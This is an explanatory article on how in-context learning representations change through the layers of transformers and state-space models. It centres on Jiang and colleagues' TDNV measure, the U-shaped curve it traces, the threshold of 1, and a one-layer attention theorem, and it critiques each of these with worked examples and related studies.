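# How in-context learning representations change through the layers of transformers and state-space models

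## What happens inside a model when it learns a task from its prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A user writes a few input-output pairs, called demonstrations, followed by a new input, called the query. The model then continues the text with an output that fits the pattern. K is the number of demonstrations.

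Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, give two short prompts that end with the same query, c. The prompt "a→b, b→c, c→?" calls for d, because each demonstration maps a letter to the next one in the alphabet. The prompt "a→A, b→B, c→?" calls for C. The model's weights are the same for both prompts, so the difference between the answers must come from the demonstrations. Somewhere between input and output, the network has to combine information about the task with the letter c.

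According to Jiang and colleagues, information about the task builds up in the network's earlier layers (the gathering phase), and the later layers combine it with the query to produce an answer (the query phase). They originally called these phases "compression" and "expansion", but the final version of their paper, *From Compression to Expression*, replaces "expansion" with "expression". Judging their account requires knowing what a layer does and which parts of a prompt can influence which others.

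### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The split differs from model to model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

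In a transformer, the architecture of most large language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. A small feed-forward network then works on each token separately, as the review of the architecture in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer l the hidden state is

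hₗ = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₗ

where e is the embedding and u₁ is everything that layer 1 added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that information, once added, stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. This matters for anyone who measures hidden states, since a vector from layer 20 can still contain something that layer 3 wrote and that no later layer uses.

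After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The next token depends only on the scores at the final position. In the letter prompts, the final token is the arrow after c. Its embedding is the same for both tasks, so any difference at that position between the uppercase prompt and the next-letter prompt must have come from earlier tokens as the model processed the prompt through its layers. This makes the position convenient to study, and Jiang and colleagues examine the final token's hidden state at each layer.

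The two phases occur at different depths in the model, not at different positions in the prompt. Position runs along the prompt from left to right, and depth runs from the first layer to the last. The uppercase prompt has ten tokens if every letter, arrow and comma counts as one, so a 32-layer model has a grid of ten columns and 32 rows, or 320 hidden states. Every layer processes both the demonstrations and the query, so even the first demonstration has hidden states at layer 32, and the query has one at layer 1.

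### Attention and the recurrent state

Information can cross from one column of the grid to another only through a layer's mixing step. In a transformer the mixing step is attention, which runs as several heads in parallel. For each token a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. (Attention's query vectors exist for every token and have nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt.) At position t the head compares qₜ with the key of every token up to and including t, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, write the weights as a softmax, which in full is

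Pₜⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √p) / [exp(qₜ·k₁ / √p) + … + exp(qₜ·kₜ / √p)]

output at t = Pₜ₁v₁ + Pₜ₂v₂ + … + Pₜₜvₜ

where p is the width of the head. The weights sum to one. The formula has no separate term for distance, so the last arrow can draw on the A of the first demonstration as directly as on the c beside it, if the vectors match.

A state-space model does without this look-back. It carries a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, from token to token and updates it at each step. The version that matters most here is Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced. In Hoang and colleagues' notation one head computes

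Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + Δₜbₜxₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜᵀcₜ + Dxₜ

The recurrent state S is a table of N rows and p columns. At each token, the layer multiplies the table by a factor aₜ between 0 and 1, then adds the new token's features, xₜ, along a direction bₜ. To produce an output, it multiplies the table by a second vector, cₜ, and adds a direct contribution from the current token through D. The layer computes bₜ, cₜ and the step size Δₜ from the input, so they change from token to token.

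The step size Δₜ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it writes the current token. The fraction kept is aₜ = exp(−λΔₜ), where λ is a learned decay rate. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mamba-3* that a large step forgets faster and gives the current token more weight, while a small one leaves the state nearly unchanged. With λ = 1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes the new token with a weight of 0.01, while a step of 1 keeps 37% and writes the new token with a weight of 1. Such a layer could record a label with a large step, then barely change its state at the comma that follows.

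The two mechanisms are closer relatives than they look. If one follows a single earlier token j through the recurrence, with the coefficients held at the values they took on that prompt, its weight in what the layer reads from the state at position t comes out as

Tₜⱼ = Δⱼ (cₜ·bⱼ) aⱼ₊₁aⱼ₊₂…aₜ

The product cₜ·bⱼ plays the same role as the match between query and key vectors in attention. Dao and Gu likewise describe their layer as attention without the softmax, multiplied by a mask of accumulated decay factors. The mask reduces the weight of more distant tokens. With an average decay factor of 0.9 per token, a demonstration 20 tokens back retains about 12% of its original weight, and with 0.99 it retains about 82%.

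State-space and attention layers also differ in how much they store. Dao and Gu give 64 and 128 as typical head widths, and Lahoti and colleagues include a Mamba-2 with N = 128 in their comparisons. At a width of 64, one head of that Mamba-2 has a recurrent state of 8,192 numbers, regardless of prompt length. An attention head of width 64 stores a key and a value for every token, or 128 numbers per token, so it reaches the same size after 64 tokens and keeps growing. This memory saving is the main attraction of state-space layers, and several large hybrid models now combine them with attention layers.

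Like a transformer, Mamba-2 has a hidden state for each token, which every layer adds to as it passes up through the model. Each Mamba-2 layer also has its own recurrent state, which it carries from token to token along the prompt. Papers on state-space models often write h for the recurrent state and call it "hidden", so readers can confuse it with the vectors that layerwise studies usually measure.

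### The consequences of causal order

Both formulas use only tokens up to position t. The demonstrations come before the query, so their hidden states cannot depend on it at any layer. An embedding depends only on its own token. If every hidden state at one layer depends only on its own token and earlier ones, the same is true at the next layer, because that layer computes position t from positions 1 to t. Changing c to f in the uppercase prompt therefore leaves the hidden states over "a→A, b→B" unchanged at every layer.

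The model cannot use the query in anything it computes about the task at the demonstration tokens. Only the tokens from the query onward can combine that task information with the query, and *Language-Switching Triggers* notes that only the last position has access to the entire input.

*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) compared causal transformers with "prefix" models, in which each demonstration can attend to all the others, including later ones. The causal models did consistently worse. For one construction of the weights, Ding and colleagues also proved that the prefix model converges to the optimal solution of a linear regression problem, whereas the causal model behaves like an algorithm that processes the examples one by one and may miss the optimum even with unlimited examples.

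The order of a prompt matters more for a recurrent model than for a transformer, because a recurrent model's memory has a fixed size. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about a document. The model needs to retain only one fact if the question comes first, but all of them if the document comes first, since the question could be about any of them. Repeating the whole prompt raised accuracy by 11.0 points on average across 16 recurrent models and six tasks. The model reads the second copy of the document after the first copy of the question, so its recurrent state can then depend on the question. Demonstrations followed by a query have the same unfavourable order as a document followed by a question. How much this hurts should depend on the task, since a rule like "make it uppercase" takes far less memory than a list of arbitrary pairs.

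The two-phase account is about the depth at which a model combines the task with the query, which causal order does not determine. The final token can read the query and the demonstrations from the first layer. In a transformer, it can read only their embeddings at that layer, and the embedding of B contains nothing about the b that came before it. From the second layer on, the hidden state at B can hold the relation between the two letters, and the final token can read that too. The architecture then allows it to combine task and query at layer 2, at layer 30, or a little in every layer, so the depth at which a trained model does this has to be found by experiment.

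### Recognising a task and learning a new one

In-context learning covers two abilities, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate. One is task recognition, which means identifying a task the model already learned in training. It depends on the inputs and labels in the prompt but not on how they are paired, so the prediction p(y | query, pairs) equals p(y | query, inputs, labels). For example, both pairs in the prompt "a→B, b→A, c→?" are wrong, but the lowercase letters on the left and capitals on the right may still be enough to suggest the uppercase task.

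Task learning means picking up a mapping that is new to the model, which requires examples that pair inputs with their labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a prompt with twelve lines of invented words, including "kludom trolom blidom -> quil" and "tratak grodak gridak -> zorp", followed by a thirteenth line with no label. Words ending in -om go with quil, and words ending in -ak go with zorp. The model could not have learned this rule from its training text, so it has to get the rule from the pairs.

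To measure the two abilities, Pan and colleagues tested three model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT), with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 text classification datasets. The first condition used the correct labels. The second used labels drawn at random from the same set, so only recognition could help. The third removed the task instructions and replaced the labels with symbols such as numbers, reassigned for every prompt, so a model could succeed only by using the input-label pairs.

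With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat the random baseline by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT model beat it by about 5. With abstract labels, extra demonstrations helped large models a lot but small models only a little. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the arbitrary symbols as with the real labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The difference in how the two abilities scale is more useful than the sizes at which task learning appeared, because these models are old and those sizes should not be taken as thresholds for current ones.

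The boundary between recognising a task and learning one is less firm than the definitions suggest, as Pan and colleagues concede. A model that learns to write 1 for a favourable review and 0 for a hostile one may be mapping the new symbols onto a distinction it learned in training, which would make this an advanced form of recognition. The same caveat applies to the layerwise evidence. The next-letter and uppercase tasks are surely familiar to any large language model, so a layer where the final token comes to represent "uppercase" may be where the model recognises a known task. The same model might work out the rule for quil and zorp at a different layer.

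### Four instruments

Most of the evidence on how representations change through the layers comes from four kinds of measurement, including measures of spread, linear probes and early exit. Measures of spread, such as Jiang and colleagues' task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), compare how tightly hidden states cluster when prompts share a task with how far apart different tasks lie. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a chosen property from hidden states, though *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) cautions that a property can be readable without affecting what the model does. Early exit, which Lincroft and colleagues call the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state to find out what the model would answer if it stopped there.

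Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run and records how the output changes. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" replaces the corresponding one in a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. Researchers can use the same method on a whole task by taking the final token's hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations and inserting it into a prompt without any. If the model then does the task, the hidden state is called a task vector.

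## What does the spread of hidden states show from layer to layer?

Suppose 100 prompts demonstrate the uppercase task, each with different letters in its demonstrations, and another 100 demonstrate the next-letter task. At any layer, each prompt contributes one point, the hidden state of its final token. If the hidden states encode the task by that layer, the uppercase points should lie close together and far from the next-letter points. Jiang and colleagues measure this with one number per layer, TDNV, and their case for two phases depends mostly on how it changes with depth.

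### How TDNV works

For task t at a given layer, let h̄ₜ be the mean of the final-token hidden states over N prompts. The variance of the task is the average squared distance from that mean:

varₜ = (1/N) × [‖h₁,ₜ − h̄ₜ‖² + … + ‖h_N,ₜ − h̄ₜ‖²]

TDNV compares this spread with the distance between tasks:

TDNV = sum over all t ≠ t′ of (varₜ + varₜ′) / (2‖h̄ₜ − h̄ₜ′‖²)

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so two tasks give two pairs, (uppercase, next-letter) and (next-letter, uppercase), which have the same value. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

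| Depth | Variance, uppercase | Variance, next-letter | Squared distance between means | Value of one pair | TDNV (both pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 10 | 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Late | 30 | 50 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Between the early and middle layers, the points within each task move closer together and the two task means move apart, so TDNV falls to a tenth of its value. By the late layer it has quadrupled. The means move further apart over this stretch too, from about 6.3 to 10 units, but the variance grows faster than the squared distance between them. A reader could not tell from the last column alone whether this had happened or whether the variances had stayed the same and the means had moved closer together.

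TDNV does not depend on the overall scale of the hidden states. If every hidden state became three times as long, the variances and the squared distance would both grow ninefold, so their ratio would not change. This is useful because each layer adds to the residual stream and hidden states tend to get longer with depth, which by itself would raise an unnormalized measure of spread.

### The U-shaped curve

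Jiang and colleagues used five letter tasks and five list tasks. In the letter tasks, the model copies a letter, capitalises it, or gives the next letter, the previous letter or the letter two places later. In the list tasks, it gives the first item, the last item, the number of items, or the first or last item in capitals. For [a, b, c], the answers to these tasks are a, c, 3, A and C. They ran 100 prompts per task, each with 15 demonstrations, by default on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a language model built for programming.

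On the letter tasks, TDNV falls through the early layers, reaches a minimum near the middle of the network and rises again towards the output. The list tasks show the same U shape, as do all ten tasks combined. Three other transformer families, Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, also show it. Jiang and colleagues include the state-space model Mamba in the comparison as well.

Two accuracy curves cover the same layers. Task-vector accuracy is how often a task vector from a given layer makes the model do the task. Its curve is roughly an upside-down version of the U-shaped TDNV curve and peaks near the TDNV minimum. Early-exit accuracy stays low through the first part of the network and climbs after that minimum.

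The three curves support one another because each measures something the other two do not. Low TDNV means that an outside observer could sort the prompts by task, even if the model never used the difference. Task-vector accuracy tests whether the model can use that difference. Early-exit accuracy suggests that the middle layers hold the task but not yet the answer, although it can miss an answer stored in a form the output layer cannot decode.

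Jiang and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each attention link matters to the answer. For layer l they compute

I = |sum over heads of A × ∂L/∂A|

where A is the attention weight from one token to another and L is the model's loss on the correct answer. A link scores highly if the model attends strongly along it and a small change in that attention would change the loss. In prompts with three demonstrations, the links that matter in layers 1 to 14 run mostly within the demonstrations. From layer 17 on, they run mostly to the final token, with layers 15 and 16 in between.

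This is more specific than the TDNV curve because it concerns where information moves. Jiang and colleagues publish a map for every layer as well as the three averages, so the change does not depend on where they drew the boundaries. But a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so cutting a link altogether might have a much larger effect than one would expect from its score, or almost none if other heads carry the same information.

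### Training and model size

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the architecture alone could produce the U-shaped TDNV curve, using Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model whose makers released copies saved during training. Every transformer starts from identical embeddings at the final arrow and mixes in more of the prompt at each layer, which might cause some of the fall and rise whatever the weights. With random weights, Amber's curve is flat. The U appears as training proceeds and then deepens.

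The shape is therefore learned, but the Amber result does not show which part of training produces it, because the model was getting better at everything over the same period, including grammar and the alphabet.

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) tracks how hidden states separate in a small transformer trained on an artificial form of linear regression, in which each prompt comes from one of several hidden concepts. The states for different concepts begin to separate at epoch 20 of training, and the separation is clear only from layer 5. By the end of training, the concepts form separate groups at layer 5 and every later layer. The score for how well the concepts can be told apart rises as the model's prediction error drops. The paper describes the encoding of tasks and the ability to decode them as emerging together.

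As in Amber, training creates the separation and the first layers do not have it, but the small model seems to lack the late rise. The evidence for this is a set of two-dimensional projections, which can show that groups remain distinct without showing how wide they are relative to the gaps between them. Groups might look separate whether their pair value is 0.1 or 0.4.

The comparison by size uses Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Larger models have a lower minimum TDNV and higher accuracy on the tasks. This is a correlation across a handful of models, and the larger ones also have more layers and dimensions in which to separate the tasks. All of the models are tiny by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the minimum keeps falling in models a thousand times the size or levels off once a model does simple letter tasks perfectly.

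### What drives the fall and the rise

Jiang and colleagues interpret the late rise in spread as the model incorporating the query. This makes sense when queries differ. In an uppercase task, for example, prompts ending in c and q have the answers C and Q, so the hidden states of that single task have to move apart as the answers form.

The letter tasks, however, use the same query in every prompt, so variation between queries cannot explain a rise in TDNV there. (Jiang and colleagues describe their averaged task vectors as means over different queries, so they did vary the query in other parts of the study.) If the query is always c, every uppercase prompt has the same correct answer, and a model that had computed it could map all 100 hidden states to nearly the same point. The final arrow token is also the same in every prompt, and only the letters in the demonstrations and their order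 vary.

This could raise TDNV in later layers in at least three ways. The first is that the model makes errors. Suppose that in each of two tasks, nine prompts in ten lead to the right answer and one leads to the other task's answer, and that each hidden state sits at one of two points, one per answer, a distance D apart. Each task then has a variance of 0.09D², the means are 0.8D apart, and the pair's value is 0.18/1.28, or about 0.14. A 10% error rate is therefore enough to lift a pair above the 0.1 of the invented middle layer, even with no other variation. Recomputing the curve on only the correctly answered prompts would remove this effect.

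Another possibility is that the denominator shrinks. The five answers for the query c are c, C, d, b and e, all single letters. The states for "copy the letter" and "go two places on" may be far apart when they represent the tasks but fairly close when they represent the outputs, c and e. If so, the means would move closer together as the model goes from representing the task to representing the output.

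The last explanation is that the final hidden state has to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, not only the top one. A prompt whose demonstrations contain m, t and x may slightly raise the scores of those letters, and another prompt will raise different ones. That would spread out the hidden states within a task while the top answer stayed the same. Plotting the variance and the distance separately would help considerably in deciding between these explanations, because the second predicts a shrinking distance and the third a growing variance.

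A simpler confound for the fall in TDNV is that the tasks differ in vocabulary. Prompts for the uppercase task contain capital letters and prompts for the other letter tasks do not. The final token's hidden state can therefore separate uppercase from the rest as early as the first layer, before the network has related any input to its label. Similarly, only the list-length task has numbers as labels. Pairs like next-letter and previous-letter test the account properly, because both prompts contain the same kinds of token and only the pairing of inputs with labels differs. Computing TDNV for each pair of tasks, instead of one total, would show how much of the early fall comes from these pairs.

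*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures the share of the variance in hidden states that remains after accounting for the task and the current token. In three experiments, this share is smaller in later layers, which looks like the reverse of the late rise. The share also shrinks as the context grows.

The two measures are closely related. Take two equally common tasks with the same variance V, a squared distance D² between their means, and the same current token throughout. The total variance is V + D²/4, so the unexplained share is

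V / (V + D²/4) = T / (T + 1/4), where T = V/D²

and T is the value of one pair in TDNV. If T rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the unexplained share rises from 29% to 62%. With a fixed token, then, the two measures have to move in the same direction.

The opposite trends must have another source. One possible source is the current token, which varies in *Task Vector Geometry*. Differences between tokens add to the total variance there but not to the unexplained part, so if the states for different tokens move further apart in later layers, the unexplained share falls even when the spread within each task and token stays the same. The other possibility is that the models and tasks behave differently. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat a late increase in spread as a general fact about transformers.

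### The threshold of 1

Jiang and colleagues treat a TDNV of 1 as a boundary. When they replace some demonstrations with wrong ones, accuracy drops sharply only when the minimum TDNV is above 1. They explain on their project page that above this boundary, the variance within tasks exceeds the distance between tasks.

This explanation does not match the printed formula, which is a sum over pairs of tasks. Five letter tasks make 20 ordered pairs, so if the sum equals 1, the variance for an average pair is only 0.05 times the squared distance. With all ten tasks there are 90 pairs, and the average falls to about 0.011. A sum would also mean that the heights of the curves for five and ten tasks can't be compared. If the curves instead show an average over pairs, a value of 1 does mean that the typical variance equals the typical squared distance. An average is therefore more likely, which would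 mean the formula is missing a division by the number of pairs. Checking the code would settle the question, but in October 2025 the project page still listed it as forthcoming.

The curve has the same shape in either case, because dividing every layer's value by 20 does not move the minimum. Only claims that depend on the curve's height are affected.

Tasks with the same TDNV can be easy or hard to tell apart, so 1 is not a natural limit, even as an average. TDNV adds up the variance over all dimensions of the hidden state, but only the spread along the line between two means makes the tasks overlap. A pair has a value of exactly 1 when the variance equals D², where D is the distance between the means. If all the variance lies along that line, the standard deviation there is D, and the midpoint is half a standard deviation from each mean. A classifier that splits normally distributed points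 at the midpoint then gets about 31% of them wrong. If the same variance is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation along the line is D/64, so the midpoint is 32 standard deviations from each mean and the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

Real hidden states fall somewhere between these extremes. The drop in accuracy near a TDNV of 1 occurred in particular models and tasks, and a different model could cross that value without losing information about the task. For the same reason, the late rise in TDNV does not mean that later layers have lost this information, since a linear probe might still identify the task without error.

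### Independent measurements of the same layers

A year before TDNV, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used a different method to find a change halfway through the network in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They gave models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects. Up to five demonstrations preceded each question. At every layer, they took the hidden state of the final token and ran an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing their number in advance. They then scored how well the clusters matched the subjects and the answer letters, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

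With five demonstrations, the match between clusters and subjects in Llama3-8b reached 0.82 at around the third or fourth of its 32 layers. At the layer with the best match, 75 of 77 clusters had more than 80% of their members from one subject. Without demonstrations, the match stayed below 0.27. After layer 16, the number of clusters dropped to between 10 and 20, and the clusters no longer corresponded to subjects.

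The evidence that later layers turn task information into answers is weaker. When the models worked from demonstrations, only the larger Llama3-70b formed clear clusters for the answers A, B, C and D, with a match of 0.35 to 0.40 between clusters and answer letters. The match stayed below 0.05 in Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b, though it reached about 0.25 in a version of Llama3-8b fine-tuned to similar accuracy. Doimo and colleagues point out that a model can answer correctly without forming such clusters, as long as its hidden states fall on the correct side of a boundary.

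Doimo and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points differ. In Llama3-8b with five demonstrations, it rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to 16.5 near layer 16, then dropped sharply over the next three layers. This can be consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that hidden states are most compact in the middle of the network, because points can vary in many directions but only a little compared with the distance between groups. Doimo and colleagues say that density estimates start to become unreliable at 15 to 20 dimensions, and the peak falls in that range.

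This is weaker independent support for the gathering phase than the resemblance suggests. Every MMLU prompt has the same task, answering a multiple-choice question, so the early clusters reflect the topic and not the task. The demonstrations came from a set with five questions per subject. If each question received demonstrations from its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all the five-shot anatomy prompts contained the same five anatomy questions, and some of the clustering may reflect this shared text. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the demonstrations from prompt to prompt.

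The change at mid-depth also appears without demonstrations. Intrinsic dimension still peaks near layer 16 of Llama3-8b, at 14 instead of the 16.5 seen with demonstrations. This suggests that a division between layers that represent the input and layers that prepare the output is a general feature of these models, and that in-context learning uses and sharpens it.

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a replication. It studies classification tasks and splits performance into two factors. Separability is how far apart the hidden states are for queries with different labels, and alignment is how well those states line up with the vectors that the output layer uses for the labels. Separability develops in early layers and alignment in later ones. Yang and colleagues report that demonstrations raise accuracy mainly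 by improving alignment, but caution that their framework may not extend to tasks with longer outputs.

Yang and colleagues compare "positive" with "negative" queries within one task, whereas Jiang and colleagues use TDNV to compare whole tasks. The results are still compatible. If later layers push positive and negative reviews towards two different output vectors, each label's group can become tighter while the sentiment task as a whole spreads out, which would raise TDNV. This would account for a rise when queries vary, but not for the rise in the letter tasks, where the query is fixed.

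The third curve has better support. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) tracks early-exit accuracy in several models with and without demonstrations, and finds that the two begin to differ significantly only from a certain depth. A model's best guess tends to improve towards the output whatever the prompt, so the comparison is needed to isolate what the demonstrations contribute. That contribution becomes readable in the later layers.

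The spread at the last layer depends on how one groups the points. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, built classification tasks that a model could not recognise by name. They labelled each sentence by whether its projection onto a direction in the model's own hidden states was positive or negative. They then tracked the final layer of eight models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, over several hundred examples.

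When sentences varied a lot along the direction, the models learned the labels, and the two classes became tighter and easier to separate as examples accumulated. When sentences barely varied along it, accuracy stayed low and the classes changed little. Across all conditions, accuracy correlated at −0.87 with the dimension of the classes and at 0.83 with a measure of how easily a flat boundary separates them. These figures pool prompts of different lengths, and two quantities that both improve with more examples will correlate to some extent for that reason alone.

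So hidden states can contract within a class at the same depth where, in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, TDNV has risen from its minimum. Xiong and colleagues did not measure intermediate layers, so their work has no bearing on whether there is a U-shape. But it does count against the idea, suggested by the earlier name "expansion", that everything spreads out in later layers.

Jiang and colleagues call the pattern universal on their project page, while in the abstract of *From Compression to Expression* they say that it appears consistently across diverse tasks and a range of architectures. The abstract's more careful wording fits the evidence better. All ten of their tasks are short mappings from a letter or a list to a single symbol, and a U-shaped curve on those is weak evidence that one would appear in a long document or a conversation. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational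 Geometry of Language Models* (2026) examined the path that hidden states trace from one token to the next in Gemma 2 models. The path consistently became straighter as the context went on in ordinary prose and structured grid tasks, but not consistently in few-shot and question-answering prompts. The paper concludes that language models have no single mechanism for every form of context.

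## How do the number, quality and order of examples change the gathered task information?

By default, Jiang and colleagues give the model 15 correct demonstrations. They also vary the number of demonstrations, replace some with wrong pairs, and vary the position of a single wrong pair in the prompt. If the middle layers hold the task information from the demonstrations, these changes should affect TDNV, the paper's ratio of spread within tasks to distance between tasks.

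Adding demonstrations lowers TDNV at every layer and raises accuracy, but only if they are new. When Jiang and colleagues lengthened prompts by repeating demonstrations, accuracy and the minimum TDNV barely changed.

There are exceptions to this. *VL-ICL Bench* (2024) tested repetition in Qwen-VL-Chat, which takes both images and text. Repeating a single example helped in a task that required the model to attach a name to a new concept, but not consistently in other tasks. Adding new examples also has diminishing returns. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), accuracy improved little beyond eight examples.

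### An ideal vector, a bias and a variance

To explain the effect of K, Jiang and colleagues split each task vector into three parts. They work at the layer where TDNV is lowest. Let hᵢ(K) be the task vector from prompt i with K demonstrations, μ(K) the mean over prompts, and μ(∞) the value this mean approaches as K grows without limit, which they call the ideal task vector. Then

hᵢ(K) = μ(∞) + [μ(K) − μ(∞)] + [hᵢ(K) − μ(K)]

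This is true because the added terms cancel. The first bracket is the bias, an error that all prompts for the task share. With few demonstrations, the mean is still close to the vector the model produces with none. The second bracket is the variance term, which depends on the examples in a particular prompt.

In the experiments, the bias and the variance both shrink roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of demonstrations. The bias is a length and the variance is a squared length, so quadrupling K cuts the bias to about a quarter but only halves the typical distance between one prompt's vector and the mean. With many demonstrations, most of the remaining error therefore comes from differences between prompts.

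No real prompt has infinitely many demonstrations, so the measured bias depends on an estimate of μ(∞). If that estimate is the mean at the largest K tested, the measured bias is zero at that K by construction and appears to shrink faster than the true bias does.

Averaging task vectors over many prompts removes the variance term but leaves the bias. Jiang and colleagues found that inserting the mean vector consistently gave higher accuracy than inserting individual vectors. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a stronger effect in a three-layer transformer trained on linear regression. A vector from one prompt did no better than chance, and performance rose steadily as more prompts were averaged, up to 50.

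Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the variance of task vectors generally fell with more examples in Gemma 3 models but tended to grow in some Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 vectors also tended to get longer. Lengthening alone raises the variance but not TDNV, so TDNV could still have fallen. The higher variance does not seem to mean lost information, because Qwen3's task vectors also became better at making the model do the task as examples were added.

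### A theorem for one layer of attention

Jiang and colleagues derive both 1/K rates for a simplified model with a single attention layer. Each demonstration is one vector, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the query is another vector. At the query's position the layer computes attention's query vector q, which it compares with the key kᵢ of each demonstration to get a score

zᵢ = φ(q)·φ(kᵢ)

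where φ is a fixed function that takes the place of softmax's exponential. The query also attends to itself, with score z_q. The layer multiplies each value vector by its score, adds the results and divides by the number of vectors:

h′(K) = (z₁v₁ + … + z_K v_K + z_q v_q) / (K + 1)

Suppose the query is the same in every prompt. Let m be the mean of zᵢvᵢ over all possible demonstrations, and V its variance. The sum then has K terms with mean m and one constant term, so

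mean of h′(K) = [1/(K+1)] z_q v_q + [K/(K+1)] m

With no demonstrations, the mean is z_q v_q. As the number of demonstrations K grows, the mean approaches the ideal vector m. The bias, which is the difference between the mean and m, is (z_q v_q − m)/(K+1).

For the variance, the constant term contributes nothing and the K independent terms contribute V each. Dividing a sum by K+1 divides its variance by (K+1)², so

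variance of h′(K) = KV/(K+1)²

The same steps give TDNV for two tasks that have the same query and the same V, and whose ideal vectors are a distance D apart. Their no-example means are identical, so the distance between their means is DK/(K+1). Dividing the variance by the square of this distance gives a TDNV of V/(KD²).

| K | Weight on no-example mean | Weight on ideal vector | Variance | TDNV value of one pair |
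|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25V | V/D² |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0.16V | 0.25V/D² |
| 15 | 1/16 | 15/16 | 0.059V | 0.067V/D² |

The variance is zero at K = 0 because prompts with the same query and no demonstrations are identical. It peaks at one demonstration and then falls. The proof by Jiang and colleagues instead gives V/(K+1), because it treats the query's term as one more random draw. The two expressions approach each other as K grows, so the variance still falls at a rate of 1/K for large K.

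The simplified model also fits the repetition experiment. If a prompt repeats n different demonstrations equally often, the model gives a pair a TDNV of V/(nD²), however long the prompt is. The weight on the no-example mean still falls as the prompt gets longer, so repetition should reduce the bias, which might be why it helped in one of the *VL-ICL Bench* tasks. Jiang and colleagues take their repetition result as evidence that independent demonstrations matter, but almost any account of in-context learning would predict it, because repeated examples contain no new information about the task.

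### Where the theorem stops

The terms zᵢvᵢ are independent only when the query vector q is held fixed, because every score contains q. The reason given in the proof, that each term depends only on its own demonstration, overlooks this. If q varies, each draw of q changes all K terms, and adding demonstrations cannot average out that variation. For example, suppose each term is one-dimensional and equals q times a random number with mean 1, where q is 1 in half the prompts and 3 in the other half. As K grows, the output approaches 1 or 3, and its variance approaches 1 instead of 0.

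The theorem therefore suits the letter tasks, where every prompt has the same query, although the demonstrations are not quite independent because they are drawn without repeats. The uppercase task has only 26 pairs, and drawing 15 of them this way cuts the variance of their average to 44% of its value for independent draws.

Dividing by K+1 is a further simplification, because softmax weights always add up to one, whereas the theorem's weights do so only if the scores average one. With softmax normalisation, the weight on the query's own value is z_q/(z_q + z₁ + … + z_K). If z_q is 9 and each demonstration has a score of 1, this weight is 0.9 with one demonstration, 0.69 with four and 0.375 with 15, which is six times the 1/16 in the table. The weight still eventually falls as 1/K, but only at much larger K.

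Some real attention heads differ more from the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examined heads in Qwen3-4B that read labels from the demonstrations at the final token. The sharpest of them kept 34% to 36% of their attention on the first token of the prompt regardless of the number of examples. One head gave 18% of its attention to the labels that matched the query when there were six such labels, and 19% when there were nine.

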